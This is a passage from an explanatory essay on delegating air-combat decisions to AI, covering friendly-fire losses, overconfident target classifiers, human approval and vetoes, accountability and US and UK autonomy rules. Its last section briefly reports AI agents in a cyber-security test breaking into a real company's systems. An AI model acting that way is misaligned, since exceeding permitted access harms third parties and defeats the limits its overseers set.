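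The official record has grown little since then. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire. In late September, the Brazilian journalist Valduga wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. He also cited experts whose analysis of images suggested that a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets.

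No published official finding supports treating the loss as a warning about AI systems, as New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait* (2026) did three days after it happened. If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire the missiles, the closest precedent is the Black Hawk shootdown of 1994, but software could still have contributed, because the Kuwaiti pilot may have been acting on a label from a display or a controller. Until investigators publish what the pilot saw and was told, the loss is weak evidence for or against automation.

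### Confident and wrong

Modern image-recognition software learns to identify targets from examples, rather than from broad written rules like those that misclassified the Tornado. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test in which such software failed. According to Defense One, engineers had trained it to find a surface-to-surface missile in pictures taken at a slant, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. The software reported 90 per cent confidence in its answers, but was right only about 25 per cent of the time.

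The software's overconfidence was more dangerous than its low accuracy. A crew can work with software that is often wrong if it reports low confidence in the answers most likely to be wrong, because the crew then knows which ones to check. Anyone who expected this software to make ten mistakes in every hundred answers would have got 75. Simpson blamed the training data, which included too few of the conditions in the test.

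That result is old, but in 2024 Bloomberg published newer figures for Maven, the US military's system for finding targets in images. Soldiers in one Army corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent for the software, and experts put the software's score below 30 per cent in snow. Current systems are probably better, but the armed forces seldom publish such scores. Both sets of figures are also for ground targets in images, which is a different problem from classifying a radar track within a minute. They still matter for air defence because they show that accuracy can fall sharply when conditions change, and an enemy will try to change those conditions.

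### What better software could have caught

Software could most easily have helped where correct data was available and people missed it. On Vincennes, an arrow showing that the airliner was climbing might have been enough. Speech recognition software could now also compare what a crew member says with the track and warn the captain that an aircraft reported as descending is climbing. For Gettysburg, a program could have compared the list of aircraft that had taken off with the list of those that had landed, much as Starsage counted the aircraft that checked in. That would have shown that F/A-18s were still in the air, but not where.

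Software could also report when its information is unreliable. The sailors on Gettysburg needed a clear warning that IFF had failed, which ordinary fault monitoring could provide without AI. A system that detected the failure could then stop treating the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility.

The Tornado is a harder case. A better classifier might have recognised an aircraft flying a published approach to a friendly base, but only if its designers had given it the approach routes and trained it on false alarms. If they had trained it on missiles from around the world, which engineers used as the basis for the 2003 rules, it could easily have made the same mistake. Designers also can't have the software classify everything on a friendly route as friendly, because an enemy who learned the route could send a missile along it.

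Faster software could make this kind of error worse. The Patriot crew used some of its minute to ask for an IFF reply. Software that fired as soon as a track met its criteria would have destroyed the Tornado sooner, leaving even less time for the label to be corrected as the aircraft's path changed. Fast software could instead keep rechecking the track until the last moment an interceptor could be launched in time, much as Auto GCAS waits before it pulls a fighter up. Timing is harder for an air-defence crew, which may need to leave time for a second shot if the first one misses.

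Copies of the same software also tend to make the same mistakes. The frigate's captain reached a different conclusion about the Iranian airliner from the cruiser's crew. Two batteries running identical software on similar data would probably have produced the same answer, and a commander might have taken the match as confirmation.

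## How much of the air battle should be delegated to AI?

Most people who have flown fighters or run air forces do not object to software that flies the aircraft, warns the crew or suggests a plan, but they disagree about whether it should also pick a target and attack it without a person approving that particular attack.

### Kendall's condition

Frank Kendall, US Air Force Secretary until January 2025, would delegate to AI once it is "doing a better job of deciding who to kill than the person". Air Force Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* reports that he said this at a Mitchell Institute event after leaving office, adding, "But you got to be confident of that." Kendall wants testers to verify that the software does exactly what its designers intended. He also thinks it should start out better than a person at their best, and that its lead would grow in a long fight because it doesn't get tired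 or afraid.

His examples involve easier tasks than the decision he wants to hand over to AI. He expects AI to be perfect at shooting pop-up targets on a rifle range, but the range staff have already decided which shapes are targets. He was also impressed that the AI flying his F-16 climbed away each time it reached the 10,000-foot floor set for the exercise, then resumed the manoeuvre. The AI flew well, but it didn't have to decide who to kill.

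Being confident that a system rarely makes mistakes also takes a great deal of testing. The probability that a system with an error rate of p makes no mistakes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. To be 95 per cent confident that software wrongly attacks fewer than one friendly aircraft in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake. If the software made one mistake, they would need about 47,000 trials in total. A simulator can run that many overnight, but only in conditions its engineers thought of. In flight with a real infrared sensor, the X-62A completed only 27 intercepts over eight flights.

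Air Chief Marshal Sir Harv Smyth, the head of the RAF, also expects machines to take over a great deal. In a Telegraph column in November 2026, he called Tempest, the fighter Britain is developing with Italy and Japan, "perhaps the last crewed fighter we will ever build", according to LBC's *RAF chief admits next generation of manned planes could be UK's last*. Tempest should enter service by 2035. AVweb quotes the rest of his sentence: "not because people will become less important, quite the opposite". He expects people to direct autonomous aircraft, set their limits and remain accountable for them.

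Smyth's prediction is about who sits in the aircraft and leaves open who picks the targets. RAF crews flew Reaper drones from the ground for years and decided on every shot themselves. Machines can therefore take on what he calls "the most dangerous tasks instead of humans" without choosing whom to attack, so protecting aircrew is a strong argument for delegating the flying but a weak one for delegating the rest of the air battle.

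Keeping the crew out of danger may even make restraint easier. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a robot can hold its fire in doubtful cases because it doesn't have to protect its own life. The captain of USS Vincennes had a crew to protect and a few minutes to decide whether to shoot. A commander who stood to lose only a drone could have waited for a better look. But some commanders might send a drone into situations they would have avoided with a crew on board.

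### The decision not to shoot

On 14 August 2005 a Boeing 737 flew towards Athens without answering the radio, as a hijacked airliner might. Two Greek F-16 pilots flew alongside it. One saw that the captain's seat was empty, the co-pilot was slumped over and oxygen masks were hanging in the cabin. The cabin had not pressurised, and nearly everyone on board had lost consciousness. The airliner later ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people. The fighter pilots could see that the airliner was probably not attacking anyone, which its radar track could not have shown.

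Pilots who argue for narrow delegation have this kind of ambiguity in mind, as Browne and colleagues did when they criticised the early AI agents. Some pilots also object on moral grounds. General Paul Selva, a transport and tanker pilot who was then the second-highest-ranking US officer, told senators in 2017 that he did not think it "reasonable for us to put robots in charge" of taking a human life. Better accuracy would not answer his objection, which was about who should make the decision.

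Pilots who see the right clues don't always act on them. In 1983 the Soviet fighter pilot Gennady Osipovich shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Sakhalin, killing 269 people. He told interviewers years later that he had seen two rows of windows and recognised a civilian type of aircraft. He did not tell his controllers, who had not asked, and he reasoned that a civilian type could have a military use. The American pilots who shot down two Black Hawks in 1994 had also flown past them for a look. These cases weaken any claim that pilots usually get it right. They don't undermine the narrower claim that somebody should be able to look for evidence the system was not built to collect, and should have the authority and the nerve to stop an attack.

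Missy Cummings makes the technical case for caution. She flew A-4 and F/A-18 jets for the US Navy, became a professor of engineering, and co-wrote the study in which drones waited minutes for their operators to notice them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, a 2017 paper for the British think tank Chatham House, she ranks tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Holding altitude is a skill with constant feedback, and computers do it well. Following a procedure is harder, because the computer has to recognise which procedure applies. Computers are weakest in new situations with incomplete information, where people need experience to guess what is going on.

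Cummings calls AI brittle, meaning that it can work well in familiar conditions and fail abruptly in slightly different ones. After advising the US road safety regulator on self-driving cars, she wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2023 that "probabilistic estimates do not approximate judgment under uncertainty". A program trained to recognise fighters and missiles may divide its confidence between the two when it encounters something else, and give no sign that both answers are wrong. The overconfident software in General Simpson's missile test fits her description. Driverless taxis have spread since then, which shows that engineers can reduce brittleness on the roads, if not yet in combat.

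Cummings doesn't think keeping a person in charge solves the problem. In a 2019 paper, she argued for "meaningful human certification" over the more common demand for meaningful human control. She pointed out that people under stress also make poor targeting decisions, and that a well-tested weapon might do better against a fixed target. She and Kendall agree that strict testing should come first, but they differ over how often a machine is likely to pass. For aircraft that manoeuvre and deceive, the evidence so far supports her view.

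### When reaction time decides

Supporters of wide delegation rely most heavily on the need for speed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May 2026 that a space-based interceptor might have to hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch, before the missile releases decoys, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Satellites would need part of that time to detect the launch, and the interceptor would need more of it to reach the missile, so a person asked to approve the shot might have only a few seconds.

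How much the delay from a human check matters depends on what else is happening. If a ship's radar is 20 metres above the sea and a missile is flying at 5 metres, the missile comes over the horizon about 28 kilometres away. The table shows how much of the available time a 20-second check would use.

| Situation | Time available | Share used by a 20-second check |
|---|---|---|
| Missile at 900 metres a second, sighted from a ship | 31 seconds | 65% |
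| Missile at 300 metres a second, sighted from a ship | 92 seconds | 22% |
| Two fighters closing from 150 to 60 kilometres at 14 kilometres a minute each | 193 seconds | 10% |
| Strike on a bridge, planned the day before | Hours | Almost none |

In the first row, the ship could be lost if the crew had to approve each shot. Navies accepted this long ago, and the Phalanx gun on many warships can detect and fire at incoming missiles by itself. The crew decides in advance, by switching it to automatic when they expect an attack. The same could be done for Michael's interceptor, but it would need some way to tell a missile from a rocket carrying a satellite, since both rise from a launch pad.

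The third row describes most of what fighter crews do at long range, and the argument is weaker there. A faster decision helps if the opponent is about to gain an advantage in the next 20 seconds. Often the opponent isn't, and waiting gives sensors time to collect more readings. At very close range, the aircraft manoeuvre too quickly for a person to approve each turn. But the pilot has normally decided to fight that opponent before the turning begins, so the AI can fly the manoeuvres without making that decision.

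### The check that commanders will want to remove

If staff need 16 minutes to plan an attack and the aircraft need 20 minutes to reach the target, the attack takes 36 minutes. If software makes the plan in ten seconds and a person checks it for two minutes, the total falls to just over 22 minutes. Removing the check would cut that total by only 9 per cent. But the check now takes up more than 90 per cent of the planning time, so anyone who measures the planning staff by speed will see it as the bottleneck.

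If the time a human takes to check a plan is compared with the time software takes to produce it, the human looks worse as the software gets faster, even if the check takes no longer than before. The DASH experiments, which measured planning in seconds and minutes, encourage this comparison. Commanders should instead measure the time until the aircraft reach the target and the harm from attacking the wrong one.

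US targeting doctrine already anticipates a move from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The phrase comes from a revision approved in April 2026 and read by Bloomberg reporters, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", and it acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine and the reply can both be true, since the doctrine is partly about the future and the reply is about the present.

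A rival's speed justifies removing the human check only where being slower would lose the engagement. If the other side attacks faster but hits its own aircraft more often, copying it would be a mistake. Each side can see how fast the other attacks more easily than how often it makes mistakes, so both may speed up for fear of a disadvantage that neither has measured.

A strike during the war with Iran shows the danger of attacking without checking that the target information is current. It hit a school in Minab, killing an estimated 120 children, according to Bloomberg. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) cites the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who blames old data in Maven, the US military's targeting system. The school had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. "People failed to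 update a database," he wrote, and others built a system fast enough to make the failure deadly. This is one scholar's argument about a strike that the Pentagon was investigating. If he is right, taking a few more minutes to look at a recent picture would have done little harm, since the building had been there for years.

### When approval is only a click

Opponents of wide delegation often ask for a person to approve every attack. Critics on both sides reply that this approval can be an empty formality. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in 2026 that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making", according to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*. He said that armed forces are giving AI more of the work and leaving less to human judgement, which lets them strike an unprecedented number of targets each day.

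The best-known testimony comes from the war in Gaza. In 2024, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a militant by a program called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They said they knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied relying on it in this way and said its analysts had to verify each target independently. Outsiders can't check the officers' account, but it is consistent with Kahn's warning about people placed in front of machines.

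Human approval is useful when the person has information the software lacks, enough time to use it, and no reason to fear saying no. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little time and hardly any information beyond what the system showed them. The captain of USS Sides had his own view of the airliner that Vincennes shot down, and reached his own conclusion. Giving an approver a second source of information would probably achieve more than adding a second approver who looks at the same screen.

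### If the link fails

A drone that needs permission to shoot cannot attack if the enemy jams its radio. Supporters of wide delegation see this as a practical reason to let drones choose targets alone. The first version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, prohibited this for drones designed to work with an operator. If they lost contact, they could attack only targets that an operator had already selected.

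If a drone may not attack new targets after losing contact with its pilot, an enemy who jams the link protects every target that appears afterwards. But if losing contact gave the drone wider authority, the enemy could use a jammer to decide when and where it acted unsupervised, perhaps near an airliner or just as friendly fighters were returning. While cut off, the drone can still search, manoeuvre to defend itself, finish an attack that the pilot has ordered, or fly home.

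The war in Ukraine offers an early example of a drone selecting its own final target. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* relays a New York Times investigation into a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station on 6 July 2026. Operators apparently sent it to the station, and its software then picked out what it classified as propane tanks. Human approval protects civilians only if the operators are trying to protect them. These operators had chosen a civilian site, so having them approve the exact tank would not have helped the victims.

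### Who is accountable?

Smyth insists that technology should "not replace accountability", and opponents of autonomous weapons would agree. Kendall wants trained operators who practise with the tools. None of them proposes that a program should be held accountable for an attack. The remaining disagreement is whether a person can be accountable for limits set in advance, or only for each attack.

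People already accept responsibility for things they don't control moment by moment. A commander who orders a minefield is responsible for where it lies, though nobody decides when a mine explodes. The law also holds commanders responsible for crimes by their forces that they knew about, or should have known about, and failed to prevent. But a commander must be able to foresee roughly what the weapon will do. If testers report that a drone misidentifies one friendly aircraft in 1,000 when its data link is down, the officer who sends it out in those conditions has chosen that risk. If nobody measured the rate, the officer can still be blamed for an error without having knowingly chosen the risk.

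The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone". The nearest operator takes the blame and so protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash to protect the driver. The summary of the USS Gettysburg findings shows how easily this can happen, because it left out the faulty equipment.

Accountability is therefore a weak argument for either side unless it comes with testing and records. An officer could reasonably answer for a drone working within limits if both were in place. Making a named person responsible for every shot without them would let investigators punish someone but would not protect the next crew.

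### The rules in force

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Congressional Research Service (2026) dates its first version to November 2012, and the latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It permits such weapons but requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean a person must approve each shot.

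Senior officials have to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against sudden attacks, such as missile strikes. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI while keeping it reliable and controllable. It makes commanders accountable for protecting free speech and privacy, but has no similar clause on who is accountable for a mistaken attack. It also directs agencies to ensure no company can disable or restrict an AI system the armed forces depend on, which removes one possible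 veto over military use. The deadline passed in early September, but no public report of a new version had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text was still the latest public version.

Senator Ruben Gallego had warned about the revision a week after the order, asking the Pentagon how it would reduce the risks to American and allied forces if a new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). Michael had already told the Senate that the directive "absolutely needs updating". He expects different rules for different levels of risk, which is sensible as long as someone has measured the risks.

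Congress had not written a standard of human judgement into law by late October, and the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging it to do so. Congress has shown more interest in being kept informed. The defence act for 2025 requires yearly reports on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves or deploys, and ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, summarises a further provision for notifying Congress within 30 days of any waiver.

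The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would go further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that it would require:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to step in or stop the system
- a fail-safe that returns it to manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- a store of reports on failures and near misses.

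It would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, contributed to the text, which aims for "ultimate human responsibility". But the committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

A Senate vote to begin debate on the bill failed on 14 July, and the House passed its own version, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The bill will lapse if it is still unfinished when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that Senator Jack Reed, whose proposal supplied much of the Senate text, is then in line to chair the committee that writes it, so the ideas would probably return.

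Testing may matter more than the wording. The Senate wants the Pentagon's independent testing office to check these systems against opponents who adapt, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command to get more drones into service. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target start date of October 2027. Under a similar Senate proposal, the new command would do some operational testing itself, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Because the command's purpose is to field drones quickly, it would have little incentive to find problems that delay them.

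British policy is similarly worded and no more precise. The Cove gives the standard as "appropriate human oversight", from a November 2024 Ministry of Defence publication, and traces it to an earlier promise of meaningful control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The 2025 Strategic Defence Review keeps crewed fighters at the centre of air defence until AI and autonomous systems are capable and reliable enough, but it doesn't quantify that threshold, so Smyth's successors will have to do so.

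All these rules fit a missile or a drone better than they fit software that manages a battle. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should also count as a weapon system. Otherwise, a drone that picks one target needs a senior review, while a planning tool that steers people towards hundreds of targets may not. This gap is real, but reviewing every planning tool as a weapon would be excessive. A rule could instead cover the tools whose recommendations people usually accept.

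### Setting limits

Commanders can give software some authority and withhold the rest. They have several ways to do it, and each fails differently.

| Limit | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Search and evade, but don't shoot | Choosing where to search can decide which aircraft become targets |
| Area | Attack only inside a closed block of airspace | A friendly or civilian aircraft strays in, or jamming misleads the drone's navigation |
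| Time | Authority expires after five minutes | The situation changes sooner |
| Target type | Missiles and drones only | The software mistakes an aircraft for a missile |
| Veto | A person can stop the attack within 30 seconds | The person is busy and doesn't notice |

Time limits matter more in the air than on the ground. An aircraft flying at 14 kilometres a minute can be anywhere in an area of about 600 square kilometres one minute after its last known position was recorded. After five minutes, the area is 25 times as large. An order to attack "the aircraft north of the tanker" can soon apply to a different aircraft. Buildings don't move, but their use can change, so information about them should also have an expiry date.

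Restricting fire to certain types of target protects people only if the targets are classified correctly. The Patriot crews of 2003 were limited to engaging missiles, but the computer classified a Tornado as a missile. Limits based on measurements such as speed are safer. A rule that allowed automatic fire only at objects flying faster than any friendly aircraft can would have spared the Tornado, though it would also have ruled out automatic defence against slower missiles.

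A veto takes less of a pilot's attention than approval does, but if the pilot doesn't respond, the drone shoots, whereas a drone that needs approval holds its fire. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, drones that needed help waited an average of 264 seconds for operators to notice, so a 30-second window for a veto could easily pass before the pilot saw it. That may be acceptable for an incoming missile, where holding fire is usually the worse mistake, but it is much harder to defend for an unidentified aircraft that might have people in it.

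Combining limits covers some of the gaps. A pilot might let two drones protecting a tanker shoot down missiles within ten kilometres for the next 20 minutes, while keeping a veto. The drones would need the pilot's approval to attack any aircraft, and would return to a safe area if they lost contact. The pilot can remember those rules under pressure. Ten overlapping zones with different permissions would be more precise in theory, but would probably cause the kind of mode confusion that may have killed the Hornet pilot in 2003.

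Limits on the AI also have to hold when it tries to get around them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security test broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, according to a report that August by the evaluation group METR. These were general-purpose agents, not military systems. Separate fixed-rule code that the AI cannot alter can keep a weapon locked outside the permitted area or after the permitted time. This code cannot judge whether an aircraft inside the area is hostile, so that judgement still needs a well-tested classifier or a person with time to look.
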